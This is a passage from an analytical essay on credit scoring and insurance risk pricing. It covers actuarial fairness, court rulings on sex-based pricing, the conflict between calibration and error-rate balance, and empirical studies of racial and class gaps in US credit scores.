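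*Seeing like a market* (Fourcade and Healy, 2017) extended the two sociologists' earlier argument from credit to other records of behaviour. It introduced *übercapital*, also called *eigencapital*, the advantage a person gets from being well placed by scoring systems. This advantage can bring better prices, quicker service and the benefit of the doubt. One of the sociologists had a card refused at a petrol station in a poor part of Oakland, but it worked in Berkeley a few minutes later. The card company's fraud check apparently took into account where a person like her would be expected to shop.

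They also argue that scores make rank look deserved. If one person misses a payment through carelessness and another because of a hospital stay, their records are the same. A third would have missed it too, but a parent paid, so the record shows a prudent borrower. Because the score leaves out the hospital and the parent, it appears to measure conduct alone, and people find it harder to object to than a rule about race or neighbourhood.

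In *Ordinal citizenship*, Fourcade (2021) compares scoring with schooling. When governments opened education to everyone, they also created a new way to rank people, by their exam results and degrees. The sociologist T. H. Marshall described the outcome as "the equal right to be recognised as unequal". In 1958 Michael Young coined the word "meritocracy" in a satire about a society whose losers believe they have only themselves to blame. Fourcade argues that credit and internet access have followed a similar course, in which people first demanded to be included and were then ranked once they were.

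Financial merit is an odd sort of merit. Fourcade notes that card companies prefer customers with long and varied borrowing to careful spenders, who hardly show up in the records. Scores can also change through no action of the borrower. Fourcade and Healy (2017) observe in *Categories All the Way Down* that a bank that lowers a customer's credit limit also lowers the customer's score, because the share of available credit in use goes up. A woman who owes 1,000 dollars on a card with a 4,000-dollar limit is using 25% of her credit. If the bank cuts the limit to 2,000 dollars, she is using 50% and is a worse risk on paper, although she has done nothing. This example may be the best support for the claim that scores create positions, because the change comes entirely from the classification.

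In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), Fourcade and Healy argue that ranking people has become the usual way for firms and governments to decide who gets what. They call this kind of classification *ordinal* because it orders people from more to less, while a *nominal* classification only assigns them to kinds. Their example is TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed to rank online game players and match them with opponents of similar ability. A game's designers decide what counts as winning, and Fourcade and Healy worry that firms now do something similar for dating, driving jobs and credit, where losing has more serious consequences.

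It is uncertain how far scores have created social positions of their own. *Seeing like a market* described what existed so far as "fragments, shreds and patches of a possible future". Fourcade (2021) conceded in *The unbearable rightness of being ranked*, a reply to four commentators, that scoring was "still very far from complete" in its reach and that its effect on the people ranked was an empirical question.

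### New ranks or old ones?

From the start, Fourcade and Healy conceded that their classification situations might overlap substantially with existing groups. The bottom of the credit scale overlapped greatly with the bottom of the income scale, and even more with disadvantaged racial and ethnic groups. The top matched the well educated more closely than it did the rich. They have conceded more over time. In 2013 they held that scoring does not simply reproduce earlier inequalities but recreates them "anew". By 2021 Fourcade argued that it partly recycles old inequalities and partly creates new ones. In *The Ordinal Society*, they write that ever more detailed records of individual behaviour gradually rebuild "the ground truth of social structure".

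Chorev (2025) argues in *The digitalizing process* that the book claims a wholly new society has arrived, which ought to have new inequalities, but mostly complains that the new order reproduces or magnifies the old ones. Fourcade and Healy do not address this tension directly in their reply, *Keeping score*, but they say that statistical methods have produced classifications that cut across traditional boundaries in unexpected ways, and that the results must be studied case by case.

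Their main argument for novelty in 2013 was that records of credit behaviour predict outcomes far better than education or race does. Better prediction does not show that the positions are new, because a record can predict better by measuring an old disadvantage more precisely. In the invented case, many people in group B default because they have no savings. A record of missed payments identifies the households without savings much more precisely than membership of group B could, so it predicts default better.

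The comparison with schooling does not help much either. Degrees were a new kind of rank, but as Fourcade says, existing elites benefited most from them. *Categories All the Way Down* gives a similar example, the *US News and World Report* ranking of American law schools. The ranking is based partly on a survey of the schools' reputations, so it measures the hierarchy it then publishes, and Fourcade and Healy think this practically guarantees that the hierarchy survives. Schools do change their behaviour to improve their rank. So a ranking can have real effects of its own and still leave roughly the same institutions on top.

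Scores seem to matter less in countries where people have less need to borrow. Fourcade and Healy contrast the United States with France and Germany, where the authorities have regarded consumer loans as dangerous and capped interest rates. Around 2012, the United States had about 5.2 credit cards per adult, the United Kingdom 1.4 and France 0.17. Americans often borrow to pay for things that a European welfare state would provide, so a bad score can keep them from getting medical treatment as well as furniture. Germany fits the contrast less well, since it has a large private credit bureau, Schufa. The comparison supports the claim that a low score does more damage where public support is thin, but it cannot isolate the effect of scoring, because welfare, interest caps and borrowing habits also differ between the countries. Strict lending rules also probably leave more people without access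 to credit.

Two other contributors to the symposium with Chorev doubt that the thesis holds everywhere. Pardo-Guerra, in *Varieties of ordinal societies*, points out that credit scores also matter in Mexico, Brazil, Chile and Argentina, but none of these countries has a direct equivalent of Credit Karma, which Americans use to track their own scores. The middle classes there may be scored without organising their lives around their scores. Fourcade and Healy accept that the extent of scoring varies, and note that the book's two main cases, the United States and China, are very different societies.

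Krippner, in *Unbundling the ordinal society*, raises the harder case of car insurers, which talk a great deal about pricing each driver by how hard they brake but still set most prices by groups such as sex, age and marital status. Fourcade and Healy answer that the law lets insurers keep these categories, that the industry is changing fast, and that a list of groups with prices attached is equivalent to a set of scores. (The two sides continue the debate in Krippner, Brubaker and colleagues (2025), *Comment and Reply*.) The equivalence holds mathematically, since any table of group prices can be rewritten as a score. But the choice of groups matters to whether the resulting social positions are new, and sex and age are among the oldest social categories.

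Chorev also questions whether separate scores will ever merge into one general rank, since a card company and a university want to know different things about a person. Fourcade and Healy reply that they never predicted a single number. But if every firm ranks people by its own measure, someone near the bottom of one list may be near the top of another, and then the positions are not much like classes. Fourcade and Healy write in *Categories All the Way Down* that classification situations matter more when markets share data and methods, which is the subject of premise 5.

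Viljoen (2025), in *Every Relevant Detail*, finds most of the book's description convincing but cannot tell whether its authors object to ranking because of the inequality or because people lose freedom and spontaneity when firms measure everything. Not every ranking is unjust, and racial inequality was unjust long before anyone recorded it in a database. A critic who thinks scores pass on old ranks can therefore rely on the existing case against those ranks, but one who thinks scores create new ranks needs a further argument, because it is not obvious what is unfair about charging the nurse and the builder the same high rate.

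### How to tell a new hierarchy from an old one

Let $z$ stand for a person's position apart from the score, including income, wealth, education, race and parents' position, and let $s$ be the score. Then

$$s = E[s \mid z] + u,$$

where $E[s \mid z]$ is the average score of people with that background and $u$ is how far this person's score differs from it. If $u$ were close to zero for nearly everyone, scores would be old ranks in a new notation. The averages by race in the Federal Reserve's report show that background matters a good deal, but averages alone cannot show how widely scores vary among people whose circumstances are alike.

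A large $u$ would establish the claim only if it also affected people's lives. Researchers would need to find that, of two people with the same background, the one with the lower score later has less money, worse housing or fewer chances. Even then, an illness might have lowered both the score and the person's earnings. Changes that come from the scoring system itself are therefore more informative, such as when a bank cuts a credit limit for reasons unrelated to the borrower or a vendor revises its formula. Economists have used some of these changes to study the effects of credit records.

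The difference also has to last. If people with unusually low scores for their background are back to normal two years later, scoring has caused them temporary hardship but has not created a rank. Taken together, these conditions separate three possibilities:

| What scoring does | Scores of people with the same background | Effect of a score change the person did not cause |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on old ranks | Similar | Little or none |
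| Widens old ranks | Similar | Lasting, with most of the losses in groups that were already behind |
| Creates new ranks | Very different for years at a time | Lasting, with losses in every group |

Real scoring systems may both create new social positions and entrench old ones. Fourcade and Healy have shown that American lenders sort people into positions with very different terms, and they plausibly explain how bad terms keep people in bad positions. They have not shown that these positions are largely independent of income, education and race, but the argument about faithful models does not depend on that. If group B's low scores make its members' loans more expensive, and the extra expense keeps them poor for longer, the ranking has entrenched an old social position without creating a new one.

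The data for such tests exist, since every score is already in some firm's files. Bonnamy, in *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society*, finds it ironic that sociologists have long struggled to measure the less tangible forms of privilege, while the scoring industry now produces ready-made, if flawed, measures of them. Most of those measures belong to the companies that do the ranking.

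## Whether pricing people by their risk is fair

A nurse and a builder who share a credit score of 620 pay the same high rate because people with such scores default more often. If that is true, it is hard to say how the lender has wronged them. Insurers defend this kind of pricing with a principle called *actuarial fairness*, under which each person should pay the cost expected of people with their measured characteristics. Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, describes the aim as premiums that match policyholders' expected losses as closely as possible. Write $L$ for a person's losses over the year and $x$ for what the insurer knows about that person. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the fair premium is

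$$\pi(x) = E[L \mid X = x].$$

If it is fair to price people by their risk, then a model that does so accurately, as instructed, treats them fairly, even when the prices help keep some of them poor.

### A hundred policyholders

Suppose an insurer covers a hundred people. Ninety have an expected loss of 100 dollars a year, and the other ten have an expected loss of 1,000 dollars. The insurer needs 19,000 dollars a year to pay the claims, so it could charge everyone a common premium of 190 dollars. Under actuarial fairness, it would instead charge each person their own expected loss. The common premium costs each low-risk person 90 dollars more than this and saves each high-risk person 810 dollars, so it transfers 8,100 dollars a year from the larger group to the smaller one.

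These figures don't show why the ten cost more. If they text while driving, most people would probably want them to pay the 1,000 dollars, since they could stop texting and the ninety have done nothing to cause the crashes.

Or perhaps the ten drive as carefully as anyone but live in a poor neighbourhood, where thieves take more cars and other drivers hit more of them. They could avoid the high premium by moving, but the extra 900 dollars a year makes it harder to save for a deposit on another flat, so an accurate price may entrench their low social position.

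In a third version, the policy is health insurance and the ten have an inherited illness. They did not choose the illness, cannot get rid of it, and need the cover more than anyone. Expected losses are the same in all three versions, so actuarial fairness requires the same premiums in each. Anyone who thinks the premiums should differ must be relying on another principle, such as that people should pay for their choices but not for their bad luck.

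Pooling risk does not always favour the poor, however. If all homeowners pay the same premium, people in cheaper houses inland subsidise those who own beach houses in the path of hurricanes.

### The case for charging by risk, and the replies

The American Academy of Actuaries gives three reasons for classifying people by risk: keeping insurers solvent, treating policyholders equitably and keeping coverage available. Solvency is the weakest of these as an argument against pooling. In the example, charging everyone 190 dollars brings in exactly what the insurer expects to pay out. The insurer needs an accurate estimate of total claims, but it can get one without charging each person a different price.

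The equity argument is that a common premium forces the ninety to subsidise the ten. Defenders of pooling reply that insurance always moves money from people who have no accident to people who do. This doesn't answer the argument, because the ninety agreed to share the risk of accidents among people like themselves, whereas the extra 90 dollars is a loss they can expect from the start. A better reply is that the ninety may not be entitled to the whole benefit of their low risk. Perhaps they are if they are cheap to insure because they drive well, but it is much less clear if the reason is that they inherited healthy genes, and measuring the risk more precisely would not help to decide.

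Risk pricing can also encourage people to take care, but only if they can change what the insurer measures. A careless driver who becomes careful saves 900 dollars a year if the insurer notices, whereas under the common premium the saving is spread over a hundred people and comes to 9 dollars each. A surcharge on a neighbourhood does not deter car thieves, and one on an inherited illness may deter people from getting tested for it. An insurer can also reward care without pricing every risk. According to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026), a California law, Proposition 103, bases car premiums on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, and allows other factors only if the insurance commissioner approves them.

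The most serious practical problem for pooling is *adverse selection*: low-risk customers leave because the common price is a bad deal for them. If half of the ninety low-risk customers cancel their policies, the average cost of the remaining 55 people rises to 264 dollars, which gives those who remain more reason to leave. A rival could speed this up by offering low-risk customers cover for 120 dollars. A single insurer therefore cannot do much pooling in a competitive market, but a government can if it makes cover compulsory and applies the same pricing rule to every insurer. Almost every US state already requires drivers to carry liability insurance. Compulsion reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some people will still drive uninsured or buy as little cover as possible.

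Defenders of risk pricing also say it helps people whom insurers used to refuse. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument in November 2026 against Keisha Waites, Georgia's incoming insurance commissioner, who wants to ban credit scores and ZIP codes from insurance pricing. The institute's *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026) quotes the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, which found that scores predict the number and cost of car insurance claims. The FTC also thought scores might make insurers "more willing to offer insurance to higher-risk consumers".

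In the example, an insurer that must charge everyone 190 dollars loses 810 dollars on each of the ten, so it has a strong incentive to turn them away. It would accept them at 1,000 dollars, much as the lender accepted all of its applicants once it could charge some of them more. So a common price may be worse for the ten than risk pricing unless the insurer also has a duty to accept customers. With that duty, the ten are better off paying the common price. Risk pricing also does little for a household that can't pay 1,000 dollars.

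Another view, which Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024) defend in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, is that a price is fair if the two parties agree on it when they are equally uncertain about the insured event. In the case of the inherited illness, the fair price then depends on when people sign. Before anyone takes a genetic test, each of the hundred has a one in ten chance of being a 1,000-dollar risk, and the expected cost is 190 dollars per person. Once both the insurer and the customer know the result, they are again equally uncertain about the coming year's losses, but they would agree on 100 dollars or 1,000, depending on the result. This view explains why secret knowledge on either side seems unfair, but it doesn't settle whether legislatures should let insurers ask for the test.

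### Accurate categories that courts rejected

Women live longer than men on average, so the same monthly pension costs more to provide for a woman. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore required its female employees to pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men on the same salary. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted the figures on life expectancy but ruled that the practice was illegal sex discrimination, because the law protected individuals and many women would not live as long as the average man. Equal contributions would mean that men subsidized women, but the Court pointed out that group insurance commonly involves subsidies, such as the one from healthy workers to sick ones.

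The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats. A 2004 directive had banned insurers from charging men and women different prices but let governments grant exemptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court struck down the exemption because it had no time limit and so could defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. The ruling took effect in December 2012. Young women pay more for car insurance under a single price than they would if the sexes were priced separately, because young men have more accidents.

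Neither court needed to find that the statistics were wrong. R Street Institute's *Why ‘big data’ will force insurance companies to think hard about race* describes race as once a common factor in underwriting, especially for life insurance. Public opinion and policy also turned against that practice, even though an insurer could no doubt have defended it with mortality tables.

The principle behind these decisions is harder to identify. Taken literally, the reasoning in *Manhart* about individuals would forbid nearly all insurance pricing, because many 18-year-olds drive better than the average 40-year-old. The principle also can't be that insurers may not use traits people cannot change, since most insurers use age. A more plausible reason is that race and sex have determined how people are treated in many areas of life, so a surcharge on either adds to disadvantages from elsewhere. Age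 is different because everyone who lives long enough is 18 at one point and 40 at another. But this reason concerns a society's history, so claims data cannot confirm or refute it.

California has continued to remove categories from car insurance pricing. The state's insurance commissioner banned the use of gender from 1 January 2019, and *Gendered Market Devices* (Krippner, 2024) opens with this case. In September 2026, a later commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed removing marital status as well, saying that prices should depend on "how you drive, not whether you’re married". Insurers had been free to use marital status since 1996 as an optional factor related to the risk of loss. Lara's objection does not depend on showing that this correlation is false, because he wants prices to be based on what drivers do.

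### Why correlation did not satisfy policymakers

Actuaries use a lower standard than Lara's. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Revision of ASOP 12 Risk Classification* (2023) reproduces the profession's rule, which requires actuaries to show that losses vary with a characteristic, but not that the characteristic causes them. Credit scores easily meet this standard in car insurance. Many American politicians still objected to their use, and the sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the dispute to find out why.

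For *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Kiviat studied debates in state legislatures, Congress and professional bodies over car insurers' use of credit scores. She drew on thousands of pages of documents and 28 hours of testimony, according to The Society Pages. Insurers argued that the scores were fair because they predicted claims. Policymakers also wanted an acceptable explanation of why someone with a bad credit record would have more accidents, and assurance that the scores did not lump together people who deserved different treatment, such as someone who had spent recklessly and someone whose husband had died. In response, insurers began to argue that credit scores indicate personal responsibility, and that responsible people also drive carefully.

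The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of US state lawmakers, first adopted a model law on credit information in 2002 for states to copy. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025) bars insurers from using income, gender, address, ethnic group, religion, marital status or nationality to calculate a score. Insurers also may not refuse someone on credit information alone or count medical debts in collection. They must make "reasonable exceptions" for people whose credit suffered because of events such as serious illness, a death in the family, divorce, identity theft or the involuntary loss of a job for at least three months.

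These rules would help both the nurse and the builder. The insurer would have to ignore the nurse's medical debts if the credit report labelled them as medical, and the builder could ask for an exception because of the divorce. But the builder would have to ask in writing, and the insurer could demand documents showing that the divorce had directly damaged the credit record. A woman who misses payments because her wages have always been low has no event to document. The score may count her missed payments even if it leaves out her income. Insurers can add other events to the list. The same worry about the whole approach appears in The Society Pages: who will be protected if only "good" people count as victims of an unfair prediction?

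Ordinary Americans reason much as the policymakers did. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) reports a representative survey of 1,095 adults, all of whom were told that each type of data helped to predict insurance claims or unpaid loans. Even so, only 36% thought it fair for car insurers to use credit scores, compared with 68% for lenders. The pattern was reversed for speeding tickets, which 75% thought fair to use in car insurance and 33% in lending.

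Respondents who called a use of data fair mostly said the data was related to what it was used to predict, and they usually appealed to common sense instead of statistics. Those who called a use unfair mostly said it mixed different kinds of people together. Half approved of insurers recording how hard someone brakes, but only about 30% approved of recording when they drive. One respondent explained that a person out late "might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer".

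Kiviat's work shows which prices people accept, and people can be wrong about fairness. A plausible causal story is also easy to invent, so demanding an explanation is useful only if someone tests it. Credit scores could predict claims because responsible people drive carefully, or because poorer people claim for small dents that richer people pay for themselves. In the second case, the scores would indicate nothing about how carefully people drive.

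### Whether scores make it harder to object

The women who challenged sex-based prices had an advantage over people with low credit scores, because they could tell who else was affected. *The Person of the Category* (2022), by Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman, builds on this difference. As Krippner and colleagues summarise it in a later exchange, the article distinguishes two ways of pricing risk. A *class-based* system groups people who share a few traits into a cell and charges them all the same price. One American car insurance table from the 1970s had 161 such cells, including one for unmarried women of 20 who had taken driver training and drove for pleasure. An *attribute-based* system, such as credit scoring, gives a person points for each trait and adds them up, so the nurse and the builder can both score 620.

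Krippner and Hirschman argue that people organise more easily around a class than around a score. They compare two American disputes about sex discrimination. In insurance, the conflict began in the 1980s and persisted, in some places even after a ban on pricing by sex. In credit, it faded soon after lenders adopted scoring in the mid-1970s. Campaigners may have stopped because they had won, since a federal law against discrimination in credit had passed shortly before, but Krippner and Hirschman argue that scoring let discrimination continue by other means and that feminists at the time knew it. However, the two cases also differ in law, industry and regulator, so comparing them cannot show how much the scoring itself mattered. Bunker (2014), in *Industry Warriors*, describes HIV/AIDS activists who also challenged how insurers classified people.

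The sociologist Rogers Brubaker largely agrees with Krippner and Hirschman but thinks that scoring is an alternative to classification. Lenders do set cutoffs, but these differ between lenders and change over time. The mortgage company Fannie Mae has six different minimum scores between 620 and 720, depending on the loan. Such cutoffs seldom create a group that anyone would recognise. Brubaker also argues that, for a firm that wants predictions, race and sex were always crude proxies for data it did not have, whereas critics often call behavioural data a proxy for race or sex. Better data could therefore match people's treatment to their measured differences more closely than the old categories did. Brubaker concludes that accuracy might be the worst feature of even a perfectly impartial system, which would change the form of inequality without reducing it.

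Fourcade and Healy rely on the equivalence between group prices and individual scores, which they illustrate with accident records for eight kinds of people, grouped by sex, location and seatbelt use. The odds of injury in a crash range from 0.035 for men in cities who wear seatbelts to 0.30 for women in the country who don't, and each figure can be used as a group's rate or as a person's score. They think the constant flow of data on behaviour weakens opposition because it makes people's rank look deserved.

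They also point out that political disputes continued after scores were introduced. The National Organization for Women sued Pennsylvania's car insurers on behalf of low-mileage drivers, who were often women. It lost the case, but the state's regulators later banned sex-based prices, and insurers paid more attention to miles driven. People can also come to identify with new labels such as "subprime".

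In their reply, Krippner and Hirschman concede that scoring makes collective action less likely but not impossible. They still distinguish scoring from pricing by group, because a calculation that could in theory be done either way may not be in practice. Car insurers, for example, still price mostly by group.

Recent events fit this more modest claim fairly well. *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers' use of credit scores* (Davidson, 2026) reports that California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan restrict credit scores in insurance, that Waites wants Georgia to do the same, and that in August 2026 Democrats in both houses of Congress were seeking data on how home insurers set prices. In these examples, the opposition to scores comes from officials rather than from a movement of people with low scores.

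### Harcourt's objection to prediction

*Against Prediction* (2007), by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, is about policing and punishment, and argues that actuarial predictions can defeat an institution's purpose in using them even when they are accurate. Suppose a town has two groups of 10,000 people, and 5% of group A and 6% of group B carry illegal drugs, for a total of 1,100 offenders. The police notice the difference and move most of their searches to group B. Group B's rate falls only to 5.8%, because its members have few other ways to earn money. Members of group A see fewer police, and their rate rises to 5.5%. The town now has 1,130 offenders, although the police were right about which group offended more.

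The result depends on how strongly each group responds. If group B responded more than group A, offending would fall. Harcourt argues that the police would need to know how each group responds before they could justify profiling, and that they usually know only the offending rates.

Harcourt also describes a *ratchet*. If the police make 1,000 random searches, half in each group, they find 25 offenders in A and 30 in B, so B accounts for 55% of those caught. If they instead make 200 searches in A and 800 in B, and offending rates stay the same, they find 10 offenders in A and 48 in B. Group B now accounts for 83% of those caught but still 55% of offenders. The members of B who are caught have criminal records when they later apply for jobs, and the arrest figures seem to justify searching B even more.

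Insurance differs from policing, since an insurer mainly wants to cover its costs. But Harcourt's first argument still applies to the claim that risk pricing encourages care. To make that claim, an insurer has to know whether the people it surcharges can respond by taking more care, and a record of past losses does not show that. His third argument also applies. He thinks prediction has changed what people regard as just punishment, because courts came to value what statisticians could measure. In a similar way, people may have come to call insurance prices "fair" when they match the data.

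### How much accuracy can justify

An insurer can answer some complaints by showing that its prices are accurate. If customers accuse it of inventing a risk out of prejudice, its loss records can prove them wrong, and without such records it has no good reply. Customers can also appeal to accuracy. If mileage predicts accidents better than sex does, a man who seldom drives can use the insurer's own standard to object to a high price for men.

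But more than one list of prices can be accurate. Suppose the insurer buys a better model, which estimates an expected loss of 1,900 dollars for five of the ten expensive customers and 100 dollars for the other five. The old price of 1,000 dollars still matches the group's average, but five people were paying ten times their expected cost. An even better model would split the groups further. If the insurer could predict every crash perfectly, it would charge each driver the exact cost of their crashes that year, drivers who weren't going to crash would pay nothing, and nobody would have any reason to buy insurance.

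A defender of actuarial fairness can reply that the principle only requires insurers to use the information they have. But then a customer's fair premium could rise from 1,000 dollars to 1,900 because the insurer bought a new data set, even though the customer drives the same car on the same roads. The Supreme Court faced the question of whether to allow the use of such data in *Manhart*, and Georgia now faces it over credit scores. The question comes up more often as models become more accurate.

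## Whether accurate scores reproduce existing inequality

Premise 3 of the argument, that rank tracks the advantages people already have, can hold even when nothing is wrong with the model, as the lender's case shows once its model produces actual scores. If low scores went mostly to people whom the model had misjudged, engineers could fix the problem by making the model more accurate.

### The same score, different mistakes

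Suppose the model sorts the 1,400 applicants into "low risk" and "high risk". In both group A and group B, 5% of the low-risk applicants would default on a loan, as would 40% of the high-risk applicants. The lender breaks even at a default risk of 20%, so it accepts all the low-risk applicants and refuses all the high-risk ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, accepted | 600, of whom 30 default | 200, of whom 10 default |
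| High risk, refused | 100, of whom 40 would default | 500, of whom 200 would default |
| Would repay if accepted | 630 | 490 |
| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 60 (9.5%) | 300 (61%) |

The default rates are still 10% and 30%, and a "high risk" label means the same thing whoever gets it. Yet people who would have repaid are more than six times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A. The opposite mistake also favours group A, since the lender accepts 30 of the 70 people in group A who will default (43%), but only 10 of the 210 in group B (5%).

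This score has *calibration*: people with the same score have the same actual default rate, whatever their group. In symbols, with $S$ for the score and $Y=1$ for default,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ \text{group A}) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ \text{group B}).$$

It lacks *error-rate balance*, under which the lender would misclassify people with the same actual outcome equally often in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the two properties in one equation. Let $p$ be a group's default rate, $v$ the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and $m$ the share of defaulters whom the lender accepts by mistake. Out of $N$ people, the lender refuses $pN(1-m)$ defaulters. For each of them it also refuses $(1-v)/v$ people who would have repaid. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who would repay gives the share of them that it wrongly refuses:

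$$\text{wrongly refused} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m).$$

In the example, $v$ is 40% in both groups, but $p/(1-p)$ is 1/9 in group A and 3/7 in group B. So even if the lender missed the same share of defaulters in each group, it would wrongly refuse nearly four times as large a share of repayers in group B as in group A.

Chouldechova examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica had found that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants it rated high risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the rates differ that much, a tool whose high-risk ratings are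 equally accurate for both groups must have different error rates for them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels, and the core of it fits in a few lines. Write each score as a probability of default. Suppose that people who repay have the same average score $x$ in both groups, and that people who default have the same average score $y$. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its default rate, so

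$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad \text{or} \quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

Two groups with different values of $p$ can satisfy this with the same $x$ and $y$ only if $y=1$ and $x=0$, which means that the model predicts every default perfectly. The only other exception is when the groups have equal default rates. Even meeting all the conditions approximately requires being close to one of these exceptions. The lender is far from both. People in group B who repay have an average assessed risk of 26.4%, which is higher than the 25% for people in group A who default. The proof also applies to a human loan officer whose judgments are calibrated.

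Suppose a rule required the lender to equalise one error rate, the share of good payers it refuses in each group. The lender could comply by accepting 422 of group B's 500 high-risk applicants, at an expected loss of 500 dollars each, or about 211,000 dollars in total. Or it could turn away 343 of group A's low-risk applicants at random and forgo about 129,000 dollars in profit. A lender minimising its costs would choose the second option, which hurts group A and does nothing for group B.

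### What American credit scores look like

The gaps in real credit scores are at least as wide as the argument requires. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. Their data covered everyone born between 1978 and 1985 whom they could match, and included parents' incomes and credit records from every fourth year between 2004 and 2020. They used VantageScore 4.0, a common score that predicts whether someone will fall 90 days behind on any account.

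In 2020 the average score was 746 for Asian people, 719 for White people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people. People whose parents were in the poorest fifth averaged 630, against 740 for those whose parents were in the richest fifth. Scores differ by about as much depending on where people grew up. Among the hundred largest counties, the average was 724 for people who grew up in Bergen County, New Jersey, and 627 for those from the city of Baltimore. Parental income does not explain the gap between Black and White people, because Black people with parents at the 90th percentile of income score about the same as White people with parents at the 25th.

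The differences in scores also last, which meets one of the conditions for calling them ranks rather than spells of bad luck. The gap between Black and White people is 95 points at age 25 and 92 at age 60. Among people in their twenties sorted into fifths by their 2008 scores, the second and fourth fifths were 134 points apart that year and 122 points apart twelve years later.

Tests of calibration and balance lead to opposite conclusions about whether these scores are biased. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people and 39% of Asian people. The figures were 54% for people from the poorest fifth of families and 43% for those from the richest. By the calibration test, the score understates the risk for groups that tend to score low. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the score took account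 of what race predicts about repayment, the average gap between Black and White people would grow from about 100 points to about 130.

In an earlier version of the study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) started instead with people who had no such delinquency between 2016 and 2020 and looked up their 2016 scores. Black people in this group had scores about 70 points lower than White people. The gap between children of the poorest and richest families was slightly larger. Even among people with no late payment of any kind from 1997 to 2020, the average score at age 35 was 773 for Black people and 788 for White people. A good payer from a low-scoring group therefore looks worse to lenders than an equally good payer from a high-scoring one.

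Unlike the invented score, the real one fails both tests, and fixing it for one would make it worse on the other. VantageScore's own analysts found no racial miscalibration in 2022, but they inferred race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced it mainly to the ZIP codes, which are an imprecise proxy for race.

Lenders set interest rates according to credit scores. A score of 620, like the nurse's and the builder's, counts as "near prime". Bakker and colleagues calculate that the average near-prime borrower pays 1,708 dollars more in interest than the average prime borrower on a five-year car loan of 20,000 dollars.

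### Wrong predictions, and what happens when race and sex are left out

Only some of the causes of a gap between groups are modelling problems. A model may be wrong about a group on average, may have too little information to tell people apart, or may accurately reflect unequal circumstances.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of a model being wrong. They obtained data on 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019, including every input to the platform's model. They compared profits across groups rather than default rates, because a group with more high-risk borrowers just inside the cut-off will default more often even if the lender makes no mistakes. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return on every group or, if it is averse to risk as this one was, slightly more on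 riskier groups.

It earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. Black borrowers and men were therefore paying less than their risk implied, and women were paying more. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a model of their own on the same facts. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. (They had to infer race and sex from names, and this is one platform.)

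The errors arose because the model did not include borrowers' race or sex. Suppose women with a certain file default 8% of the time and men with an identical file default 12% of the time. A model without data on sex will estimate a default rate near 10% for both, and a lender using it will overcharge the women. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and sex to the model would correct its errors, but US fair-lending law forbids using them. The correction would lower prices for women and raise them for Black borrowers, so whether greater accuracy helps a disadvantaged group depends on the group and on which error is corrected.

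Leaving out race and sex also does not make the groups' results equal. The lender in the invented case never used group membership, and the gap is still large. Someone who saw only the risk levels could guess "A" for every low-risk applicant and "B" for every high-risk applicant, and be correct for 1,100 of the 1,400. Facts that help predict group membership are *proxies* for it. If a developer deletes group membership from the data, the model can still use the remaining proxies to recover part of what membership predicted.

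People use the word "proxy" for two kinds of fact. A borrower's address might predict default only because it indicates race, and predict nothing among people of the same race. Missed payments predict default within every racial group, but are more common in some. A developer who deletes the address removes an indirect way of using race. Deleting missed payments hides the difference between people who repay their debts and people who don't, in every group, and some good payers in the groups where missed payments are more common would lose out.

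In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) trained separate models for minority and other mortgage applicants and found that the same facts in credit records predicted default in much the same way for both groups. Flexible machine-learning models were better than a simple formula at predicting from a credit record whether an applicant belonged to a minority, but this did not change their accuracy for either group. A language model that reads whole applications can also use names, addresses and phrasing, so deleting the "race" field removes even less of the information it could use.

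### Noisy predictions

A model can be right about a group on average and still predict poorly for the individuals in it. Blattner and Nelson studied this with the credit records of 50 million Americans. Lenders never see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, so the economists looked at whether refused mortgage applicants kept up with their other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, over the next two years.

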